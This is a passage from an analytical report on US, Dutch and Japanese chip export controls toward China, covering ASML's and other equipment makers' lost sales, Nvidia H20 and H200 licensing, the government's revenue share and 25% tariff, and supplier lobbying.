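Tom's Hardware attributes the fall in 2025 to US and Dutch export rules, which may have contributed, but the decline looks at least partly like the end of a buying spree. ASML's *Financial performance* describes that year's DUV business in China as stronger than the company had expected. In October 2025 Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, predicted that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026 from what he called a very strong business in the previous two years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’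 in 2026* (2025).

The decline has also been smaller than ASML expected. In January 2026 ASML predicted that China would provide about 20% of its revenue, in line with China's share of its order backlog. That percentage has hardly changed since, but ASML has raised its forecast of total sales for the year from €34–39 billion to €44–45 billion. Chinese customers are therefore on course to spend about a fifth more than the company expected.

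### What ASML cannot sell

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withdrew the export licence in 2019 under US pressure, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *ASML “中 반도체 장비 국산화 멀어”* (2026). The other restrictions cover immersion machines, the most capable DUV equipment, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features. The Dutch government revoked the licences for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024). Certain advanced Chinese plants also could not get the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML can still sell many other immersion models in China.

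ASML estimated in January 2024 that the restrictions would reduce its sales in China by 10% to 15% that year. Its sales there rose by about 40%, but the estimate could still have been right, because sales might have risen further without the restrictions. If ASML meant 10% to 15% of its 2023 system sales to China, it lost between €0.6 billion and €1.0 billion in revenue. If it meant a share of what it would otherwise have sold there in 2024, it lost between €1.0 billion and €1.6 billion. Even €1.6 billion is less than 6% of ASML's total sales in 2024.

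This estimate presumably leaves out EUV machines, which ASML had been unable to sell to China for years. ASML (2026) reported €11.6 billion in EUV system sales for 2025, from 48 machines, or about €240 million each. If China had accounted for 15% of those sales, the same as its share of all ASML system sales in 2022, it would have spent about €1.7 billion on EUV machines. At China's 2025 share of about 32%, it would have spent €3.7 billion. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how many machines Chinese chipmakers would have ordered.

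ASML's net loss from the EUV ban is smaller than the value of the EUV machines it could not sell to China. A Chinese plant with EUV would need fewer immersion machines, because it could avoid many of the repeated passes that DUV requires. Segye Ilbo reports that Chinese chipmakers have come to rely more on immersion equipment because they cannot get EUV, and cites a Washington think tank's estimate that Chinese-owned plants had acquired 343 immersion machines by early 2026. ASML can make about 130 such machines in 2026. Some of the 343 may have come from Nikon, a Japanese competitor, but ASML has clearly recovered part of its lost EUV revenue by selling immersion machines to the same customers.

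### American and Japanese equipment makers

The American companies estimated their lost revenue soon after the October 2022 export rules. Lam Research told investors that month to expect $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion less revenue in 2023. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, estimated that it would lose between $600 million and $900 million in 2023. Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in the quarter then under way.

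Their sales to China soon rose anyway. Lam sold about $4.5 billion of equipment and services there in the year to June 2023 and $6.3 billion the following year, as China's share of its revenue rose from 26% to 42%. Applied Materials' revenue from China rose from $7.2 billion in fiscal 2023 to $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024. The forecast losses were probably real, since the rules stopped deliveries to certain advanced plants, but Chinese makers of older chips bought more than enough equipment to make up for the lost sales. Some of those purchases may have been stockpiling.

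China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to about 44% in the following year. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, during that second year.

An expected loss can disappear quickly if Washington suspends the rule behind it. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Applied Materials estimated that the change would cut its revenue by $110 million that quarter and by $600 million in fiscal 2026. In November 2025 Washington suspended the rule for a year, covering nearly all of fiscal 2026, so the company cannot have lost much of the $600 million.

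### Servicing the machines already in China

ASML keeps earning revenue from a lithography machine long after selling it. Its *Strategic report* says that about 95% of the systems the company has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and their owners pay for maintenance, parts and upgrades. These installed-base sales came to €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's revenue, and passed that figure in the first nine months of 2026. They are nearly as profitable as system sales, with a gross margin of 51% in 2025 compared with 53%.

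A government can restrict servicing separately from sales. Clubic points out that limits on servicing, spare parts and updates can matter as much as limits on the original sale. Chinese plants already have hundreds of immersion machines. A ban on new machines would not affect these, but a ban on servicing would make them harder to keep running. Stockpiling is less useful against a servicing ban, because a chipmaker can store spare parts but would still need the supplier's engineers.

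The United States already uses this control to some extent. Its rules limit the support US persons can give to advanced chip plants in China, even for equipment not of American origin. In October 2022 ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the new rules allowed.

ASML earned about €1.3 billion from servicing and upgrades in China in 2024, which is small compared with its machine sales there. But a supplier told to stop servicing would lose this kind of revenue every year for as long as the machines would have stayed in use. It could not offset the loss with a last-minute rush of orders, as it can when a government announces a ban on sales.

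### Losses so far and losses still threatened

Lam, KLA and Applied Materials have the best evidence of a loss, since each gave investors a forecast of the loss from a particular rule. These forecasts do not account for the extra equipment that other Chinese customers bought. ASML's evidence is weaker. Its estimate for 2024 was a percentage with an unclear base, and in June 2023 it had said that the controls would not materially affect its profits because demand from other countries would compensate, according to Dutch News' *ASML sees “positive developments” but maintains 2024 forecast* (2024). Tokyo Electron's sales figures show no loss from the Japanese controls of 2023, although sales might have risen faster without them.

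The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could easily cost ASML more than the €0.6 billion to €1.6 billion that the company may have lost to export controls in 2024. The bill would restrict more of ASML's DUV machines. About a fifth of ASML's revenue still comes from China, according to IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026). That is roughly €9 billion at the sales level forecast for 2026. Only part of that would be at risk, because ASML also sells China simpler machines.

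Nvidia's share is now only about 7%. Equipment makers have lost less than Nvidia so far but depend more on China, so they have a stronger reason to oppose new restrictions than to campaign against existing ones. A coalition that tried to restrict older machines or servicing would probably meet more resistance from them than it did over EUV.

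## How did US policy on selling Nvidia chips to China change in 2025 and 2026?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, agreed to license them, and then opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200. It still refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips. Officials gave reasons for most of these decisions, and reporters and critics have offered others, mainly Nvidia's lobbying and China's control of rare earths.

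A coalition would need to know which reasons for the policy change mattered most. Governments could compensate a supplier for lost sales, but this would not help if the pressure came mainly from a country that could retaliate by cutting off their mineral supplies.

### The H20, April to August 2025

On 9 April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. They were concerned that buyers might use the chips in Chinese supercomputers, according to RTHK's *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025). Nvidia at first expected the requirement to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter, but eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion.

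The security reason for restricting the H20 is documented, but it does not explain the timing well, because the chip was within the existing limits and Nvidia had been selling it openly. Trump had announced large tariffs on 2 April, a week before the licence requirement. The restriction may therefore also have been a move in a trade dispute, though this is only an inference from the dates.

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences to sell its H20 chip to China. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the decision was part of a deal in which China would resume shipments of rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers need for motors and weapons. He also said the government wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. Developers who have written software for Nvidia's chips must rework it before they can use Huawei's.

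The H20 had not changed between April and July, so either officials had become less worried about supercomputers, or they were still worried but thought the magnets were worth the risk. Lutnick's account suggests the latter. His department issues the licences, so he was in a position to know, but he had a reason to present a retreat as a deal.

BIS licensed H20 sales in August, and Huang agreed to give the government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia sold very few H20s under these licences. In October, Huang said that Nvidia was "100% out" of China and that its forecasts assumed no revenue there, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*.

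### Blackwell refused, the H200 allowed

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in South Korea in late October 2025 and reached an interim trade deal. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On 2 November he said the United States would not let any other country have the most advanced Blackwell chips.

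Trump can't have meant this literally, since Nvidia had said two days earlier that it would ship 260,000 Blackwell chips to South Korea, as Quartz noted. But he did refuse to let China buy the chips, saying he wanted to preserve America's technological lead, though he did not rule out selling Chinese buyers a weaker version. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, compared selling even a weaker version to giving Iran weapons-grade uranium, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump nem engedi külföldre az új amerikai AI-chipet* (2025).

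On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The decision also covered AMD's MI325X. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In its press release of 13 January 2026, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, BIS instead said the purpose was to strengthen national security, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

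Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China defend the sales on security grounds. They argue that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, and that the United States is better off if they buy American ones, because a total ban would give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. Huang made this case to House members on 1 December 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales*. This argument depends on China developing its own chips more slowly if it can buy Nvidia's, but Beijing's limits on imports of the H20 and H200 suggest that it wants domestic chips either way. Opponents also argue that China could use the imported chips to train military AI in the meantime.

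It is unclear how much Nvidia's well-documented lobbying affected the decision. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Kessler's argument was also close to Nvidia's, though he could have reached it independently. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* interprets the decision as a sign of Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump. However, Nvidia had also pushed for permission to sell Blackwell and never got it. Lobbying might therefore have helped Nvidia win approval for an older chip but not been enough for a newer one.

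There is less evidence that Washington allowed H200 sales in exchange for rare earths than that it made such a trade with the H20. Trump announced the H200 decision less than six weeks after his meeting with Xi, and AsiaOne describes the result as a licensing agreement that the two governments negotiated. But BIS did not mention any Chinese concession when it explained the new policy. It would be strange for Beijing to bargain for the H200 and then restrict imports of it, unless it wanted only a small number or the option to buy.

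### The conditions of January 2026

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and MI325X fall within these limits.

An exporter had to meet several conditions to qualify. Some served BIS's stated aims of preventing China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply, and of stopping exports from using factory capacity that American customers needed. The others concerned who would use the chips and whether the chips were as described.

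| What the exporter had to certify | What the condition was meant to prevent |
| --- | --- |
| Exports would not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips or take factory capacity from US customers | Shortages in the United States |
| Total exports of a model to China and Macau would be at most 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for use in the United States | China acquiring more of this computing power than the United States |
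| The chips were not for military or weapons use, and barred companies would not have remote access | Use by the Chinese military or companies under US restrictions |
| The buyer screened its customers, and the exporter described the site's security and listed remote users from China, Russia and other specified places | Unauthorised users renting or otherwise gaining access to the chips |
| An independent American laboratory would test each shipment in the United States | Export of chips more powerful than the licence allowed |

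BIS measured the 50% limit in total processing performance (TPP), counting shipments from when the model first went on sale in the United States to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to US customers for use in the United States, for example, it could export up to 400,000 to China in total. If it had already exported 300,000, a new licence could cover only 100,000 more. The limit would stop rising once US customers stopped buying H200s in favour of newer chips.

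This formula makes it pointless to design a chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales has an export limit of zero. BIS also required that the chips already be on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

The limit applied to each model separately, so a Chinese company could also buy AMD chips up to AMD's own limit. It did not count chips that Chinese companies rented abroad or smuggled in. The 50% limit therefore did not guarantee that China would have at most half as much AI computing power as the United States.

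The supply condition was probably less strict in practice than it looks. Permitted buyers want more AI chips than suppliers can make, so if a factory could use the same capacity for either country's orders, filling a Chinese order would make an American customer wait. Nvidia still received licences from February 2026, so either it had H200s or factory capacity that American customers did not want, or BIS interpreted the condition loosely.

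Laboratory testing was easier to arrange because it took place in the United States. The laboratory had to be American and have no financial stake in the sale, but it could test a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. The exporter also had to explain any changes to the chip's specifications since its launch. These requirements made it difficult to sell a more powerful chip under an approved name.

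It would be much harder to check how a Chinese company used the chips after they arrived. For example, a company renting out computing power needed BIS's permission to give undisclosed users model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), but it could copy the weights without sending anything across a border. BIS promised to check the exporters' certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but did not say how it would detect a transfer inside China.

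The easier review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them to the United States for testing and paid a 25% tariff to import them. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China would still have faced a presumption of denial. So would a shipment to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia.

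BIS expected case-by-case review to bring about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies would be more likely to apply. It made the change without prior public comment or a vote in Congress, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows, and could reverse it just as easily. For its threats to be credible, a coalition would need a policy that is harder to reverse.

### Ten approved buyers and the halt in shipments

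By November 2026, the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. She also did not say that Washington had withdrawn its approval, so the halt is not evidence that US policy on the H200 had changed.

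Beijing's import limits are the best-documented obstacle to further sales. If about 600,000 H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, as Reuters reported, Nvidia had little reason to send more. It also can't have counted most of those chips as sold, because its licensed Hopper sales to China since May had brought in at most $3.3 billion. Across 600,000 chips, that would be at most $5,500 each, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Still, Beijing had been restricting imports for months, so the limits do not explain why Nvidia stopped when it did.

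Political pressure in the United States fits the timing better. According to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*, Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump intervened.

On 16 November BIS tightened its rules on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The next day, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, and Kress confirmed the halt. According to CBS News, Dilin Wu, an analyst at the brokerage Pepperstone, told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to be trying to reassure regulators, but that nobody outside the company knew exactly why it had stopped. Her explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

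Nvidia may also have decided that the remaining sales, which had made up only about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to October, were not worth the risk of more criticism in Washington. Huang's written testimony to the Senate after his return, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describes new compliance staff and software to detect smuggling but does not explain the halt.

### Chips and the trade truce

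US restrictions on chips and Chinese restrictions on minerals have become part of the same dispute. After BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of violating understandings between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets the "understandings" as the trade truce. The complaint shows that Beijing considers new chip restrictions relevant to the truce, but it does not show that Washington had promised to avoid them.

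China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in goods ranging from chips to military equipment. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, but the ministry extended it on 24 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted to do, but still had "many options".

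Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November without reaching a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). In a report published by NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing attributed the latest restrictions to divisions in the US administration and therefore had an incentive to stay close to Trump. She also thought China should hold off on restoring its rare-earth controls, because restoring them would end the truce.

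Other parts of the administration took a harder line. On 30 November the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned American companies about growing risks in China, including prosecution and the seizure of assets. The Treasury and Commerce departments did not join the warning. A former senior Trump official said it was meant to give Washington leverage against China's control of critical minerals, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, which cites Reuters.

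The threat of losing Chinese minerals probably helped persuade Washington to license the H20, but it did not stop BIS from tightening its rules on rented computing power. The minerals seem to have given China bargaining power but not a veto. A coalition might face similar pressure from China or another country that supplies something its members need. Even if it compensated chip companies for every lost sale, carmakers or defence companies running out of parts could still press it to relax its restrictions. Most countries outside the coalition could not retaliate in this way.

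### Blackwell and the decisions still pending

In November 2026, Trump still refused to allow Blackwell sales to China, but he no longer spoke of the refusal as permanent. He told Fox News from Shenzhen that he would approve them in "two years or three years", when something newer had replaced Blackwell. He described the chips already approved for China as "semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

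This was not a commitment. Two years from November 2026 is just before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and three years is after it. The January rule also has no schedule for allowing newer chips, so BIS would have to raise its performance limits or grant a licence despite the presumption of denial.

The reason Trump gave matters more than the date. If the United States approves each generation of chips once it is no longer the best, China faces a delay rather than a permanent refusal. A delay of two or three years could still hurt a country competing at the frontier of AI, but a country that is content with older chips could wait instead of signing an agreement.

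Congress may make the refusal harder to reverse. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, are behind the AI Overwatch Act, which would block Blackwell sales to China. In November, negotiators were in final talks about including it in the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Warren said that Huang had successfully lobbied against restrictions in the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Infokava reported that, according to Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang told House members on 1 December that he still thought Nvidia should be allowed to sell Blackwell to China.

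Senators of both parties criticised Huang at the hearing over chip smuggling and national security. He said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had complied with export controls. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

As of early December, Trump and Xi planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with trade and AI regulation among the expected subjects, according to the German investors' briefing *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*. China's suspensions of its rare-earth export controls and of an extra 24% tariff on American goods are due to expire on 10 January 2027.

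## What happens when a government takes a share of the sales it restricts?

The US government loosened its chip controls on China in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and both times it sought a share of the sales revenue. An export control usually costs a government some tax revenue, because its companies earn less. If the government also takes a cut of the sales it permits, it loses more by blocking a sale, and critics think this could distort its judgement of which chips are safe to sell.

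### The 15% arrangement

When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in August 2025, it announced it would take 15% of the revenue, and it made the same deal with AMD for the MI308. Fortune (2025) reported that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were already presenting the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

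The government's share could have been substantial. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, and 15% of that is $690 million.

Very little of this arrangement was in writing. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% of its revenue from licensed H20 sales but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Capital Brief (2025). Nvidia also warned that any such request might lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said in an interview that Nvidia already had its licences and owed nothing until she saw "a true regulatory document", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Can’t Pay US 15% Unless Trump’s Plan Formalised, Says CFO*.

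Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 under these licences, so 15% would have been about $9 million. AMD sold $390 million of MI308s to China in late 2025, so 15% would have been about $59 million. It is unclear whether either company paid.

### The 25% tariff

Trump wanted a larger share of H200 sales. Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that the president had personally asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang suggested 15% and accepted when Trump decided on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

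This time Trump issued a legal document, Proclamation 11002, on 14 January 2026. It put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips from the next day. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces New 25% Section 232 Tariff* explains that the proclamation rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust import duties for national security reasons.

An import tariff can work as a charge on exports when chips pass through the United States on their way abroad. BIS requires testing that brings each H200 from Taiwan into the United States, and Nvidia owes the tariff when the chip arrives. Most chips that stay in the country are exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, lists use in US data centres and repairs among the exemptions. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback. EY's *US Section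 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation rules this out, so Nvidia cannot get its money back when the chips leave for China.

The tariff brought in little at first. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October. A 25% tariff on that amount would be $600 million.

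The $600 million is right only if the tariff applies to the price that the Chinese customer pays, which is uncertain. US customs normally values an import at the price paid for it when sold for export to the United States. If Nvidia buys the chips from its manufacturers in Taiwan and imports them itself, that price may be closer to its costs. Nvidia's company-wide costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so a tariff on cost would have raised only about $150 million. *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, by Jacobs, says that Washington receives a quarter of the value of each chip sold to China, which supports the higher figure. Nvidia's report for July gives the rate but not the value it applies to. The next quarterly report might have clarified this, but Nvidia postponed it on 4 December while it reviewed what it had told investors, according to Mediafax's *Jensen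 Huang, șeful Nvidia, a spus de 260 de ori „nu știu”*.

The tariff is also worse for Nvidia than a 25% share of revenue in one respect, because it is due when chips enter the United States, whereas a revenue share is due only on chips that are sold. If the H200s waiting in Hong Kong had passed through the United States for testing, Nvidia owed the tariff on them even if Beijing never let them in.

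### Legal objections and defences

Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* describes two legal obstacles to charging for exports. The US Constitution prohibits taxes and duties on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 prohibits fees for export licence applications.

It is not very convincing to defend the 15% as voluntary when the same government decides whether Nvidia gets its licences. Companies may give the government money, and no rule ordered Nvidia to do so, but without a rule the arrangement was unenforceable. To make Nvidia pay, the administration would have had to write one, and a rule requiring 15% of export revenue would look a lot like an export tax. This may be why no regulation had appeared when Nvidia reported in August.

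Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after a closed session on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had warned that there was no legal way simply to hand over profits. The administration then devised the tariff as a workaround, Meeks said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal*. Meeks opposes the deal and is summarising someone else's testimony, so his account should be read with some caution. But it fits reporting from December 2025, a month before the proclamation. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explained then that sending the chips through the United States would let the government treat its share as an import tariff and avoid the laws against export taxes.

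The tariff is easier to defend than the 15% share of sales, because the president has statutory authority over import duties and the chips do enter the country. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, it should face less legal scrutiny for that reason. The ban on licence fees also looks like less of a problem, because Nvidia owes nothing for applying for a licence or for holding one it never uses.

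The remaining objection is that the tariff is effectively an export tax. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a charge on chips "not intended for use in the United States". The government requires Nvidia to import the chips, taxes the imports, and exempts similar chips that stay in the country. A judge might well call that a tax on exports because of its effect, but one who focused on the law's form would see an ordinary import duty.

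The security reasoning also fits these exports poorly. The White House said the tariff would encourage domestic chip production and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, but an H200 that passes briefly through an American laboratory on its way to Alibaba does not make the United States more reliant on Taiwan.

The companies that pay the tariff would have the clearest grounds to challenge it, but a company that hopes for more licences is unlikely to sue the government that issues them. Nvidia has publicly said that the policy "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America".

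### Does a charge put a price on security?

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected in August 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either", as Cameron recalls. Part of his objection seems clearly right, because a payment does not change what a chip can do. If an H200 in a Chinese data centre is too dangerous to allow, it is just as dangerous after Nvidia has paid the tariff, and if it is safe enough, there is no security reason to charge for it.

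Officials might take the middle view that the sale carries a modest risk, that testing and quantity limits reduce it, and that the public should be compensated for bearing the rest. Governments charge factories for pollution on similar grounds, and doing so doesn't mean they are indifferent to it. But BIS had presumed that such sales should be refused because of the military danger, and that reason for refusal is harder to defend if the government will accept the risk for a fee.

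The money probably had little influence on the H20 decision. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that the government had promised licences, the 15% share became public only in August, and no published rule tied the licences Nvidia then held to a payment. The evidence of influence is stronger for the H200, because Huang described the payment as what Nvidia gave in return for permission to ship. Money has not been enough to get Trump to approve Blackwell sales to China, although Huang told the House members that Nvidia would "of course comply" with a 25% charge on those sales too.

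The evidence shows that the president haggled over the terms for allowing a sale that his own officials had treated as a danger. That does not mean Washington will sell anything for the right price, but a country facing refusal by a coalition might reasonably treat the refusal as the start of a negotiation, even if the sums were small.

### Does a charge reduce sales?

Taxes usually reduce sales because sellers raise their prices and customers buy less, so defenders of a charge can argue that it discourages the sales it applies to. But Nvidia reports that it could not pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers, so the tariff gave them no reason to buy fewer chips.

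A 25% tariff on H200s probably gave Nvidia little reason to sell fewer of them to China, because about half the price would still be profit. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, according to Reuters figures in Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. If a chip costs Nvidia a quarter of its price, based on the company's average margin, Nvidia makes $20,250 on each one without the tariff. The tariff takes $6,750 of that and leaves $13,500. Even at the 50% that Trump first asked for, Nvidia would have kept $6,750. The charge would have to reach about 75% to wipe out the profit, though the margin on the H200 may be different from the average.

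The calculation changes if another customer wants the same chip. Nvidia would make $20,250 by selling it elsewhere at the same price but $13,500 by selling it to China, so the tariff would give Nvidia a reason to serve Chinese buyers last. This effect was probably weak for the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had too many of at one point in 2026. It would be stronger for Blackwell, since Nvidia could not make enough of its newer systems to meet demand.

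Defenders of the charge also argue that it compensates the public. If the tariff raised $600 million in the quarter to October, it raised less than $2 per American. Whether this is fair compensation depends on how much harm the chips do, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. The money goes only to Americans, although US allies would share the risk.

### Is the money large enough to matter?

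The critics' second argument is that a treasury that earns money from chip sales will want more of them, and may press for looser controls. Federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion a year, or about $570 million an hour, gives a sense of how strong this motive could be.

| Sales | Value | Government's share | How long the government takes to collect as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20s sold under the 2025 licences | $60 million | 15%, or $9 million | About a minute |
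| H20s sold in the quarter to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 15%, or $690 million | About 70 minutes |
| Licensed Hopper chips sold in the quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25%, or $600 million | About an hour |
| All the H200s that Washington had approved by November 2026 | $15.7 billion | 25%, or $3.9 billion | About 7 hours |
| All the H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered | $54 billion | 25%, or $13.5 billion | About a day |
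| Huang's latest estimate of the Chinese market, per year | $100 billion | 25%, or $25 billion | Just under 2 days |

The second row is hypothetical because the 15% arrangement did not yet exist. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figure of nearly 580,000 approved H200s in November. Both H200 rows assume the $27,000 price, and all the 25% rows assume the tariff applies to the sale price. The last row relies on Huang's statement to House members that Nvidia had left behind a market of about $100 billion a year, twice what he estimated in November 2025.

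An hour's revenue is too little for a finance ministry to risk national security over, and even $25 billion is only 0.5% of what the government collects, although budget officials would notice it. Customs duties go to the Treasury, not to BIS, so the officials who review licences do not get a bigger budget by approving them. The money probably matters more as something a president can announce, as Trump did when he presented the 25% as a benefit to taxpayers.

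The Treasury had an interest in these sales even before any special charge, because Nvidia pays income tax. At a 75% gross margin, $2.4 billion of sales yields $1.8 billion of profit, and the tax on that would be about $300 million at the 16.5% rate Nvidia reported for the quarter to July 2026. With the tariff, taxable profit falls to $1.2 billion and the tax to about $200 million, but the government also collects $600 million in duty, which brings the total to about $800 million. This rough estimate ignores Nvidia's other costs and the part of its tax that goes to foreign governments, but it suggests that the tariff nearly triples what governments earn from a sale. The other countries in a coalition would also lose some tax revenue whenever their companies refused a customer, even if those countries never charged a fee.

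The government may acquire a larger financial interest. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, and White House officials considered the idea serious, although he had not yet raised it with the company, according to Cameron. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, so the government's share with even a 5% stake would have been about $3.3 billion, more than five times the highest estimate of the tariff. Most of that would not have reached the Treasury in cash, but any export control that hurt Nvidia's share price would also have reduced the value of the government's investment.

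## How do suppliers press for looser rules, and does it work?

Chip companies have a much larger stake in selling to China than the Treasury does. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies in this position can often defeat a policy that benefits almost everyone else. When a policy helps a large group, each member benefits whether or not they work for it, so most do nothing and hope others will act. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone.

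Suppose that refusing to sell chips to a country is worth $10 a year in safety to each of 340 million Americans, or $3.4 billion in total, and costs one company $2 billion a year in profit. The refusal is worth keeping. But the company would spend $50 million to end it, while hardly anyone would take an afternoon to write to senators over $10, especially as one more letter is unlikely to change anything. Officials therefore hear mostly from the company. A coalition of countries would have a worse version of this problem, because people in countries that contributed nothing would also benefit.

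Olson's theory predicts that suppliers will lobby harder as their losses grow, that the largest supplier will do most of the lobbying, that few people will lobby against them, and that the rules will tend to loosen. Evidence against the theory would include well-organised groups lobbying for controls, or governments tightening the rules while suppliers were spending the most to prevent it.

### How Nvidia lobbies

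US companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, and Nvidia's spending has risen much as Olson would predict.

| Year | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | $90,000 |
| 2023 | About $0.5 million |
| 2024 | $0.64 million |
| 2025 | $4.95 million |
| 2026, first three quarters | $4.69 million |

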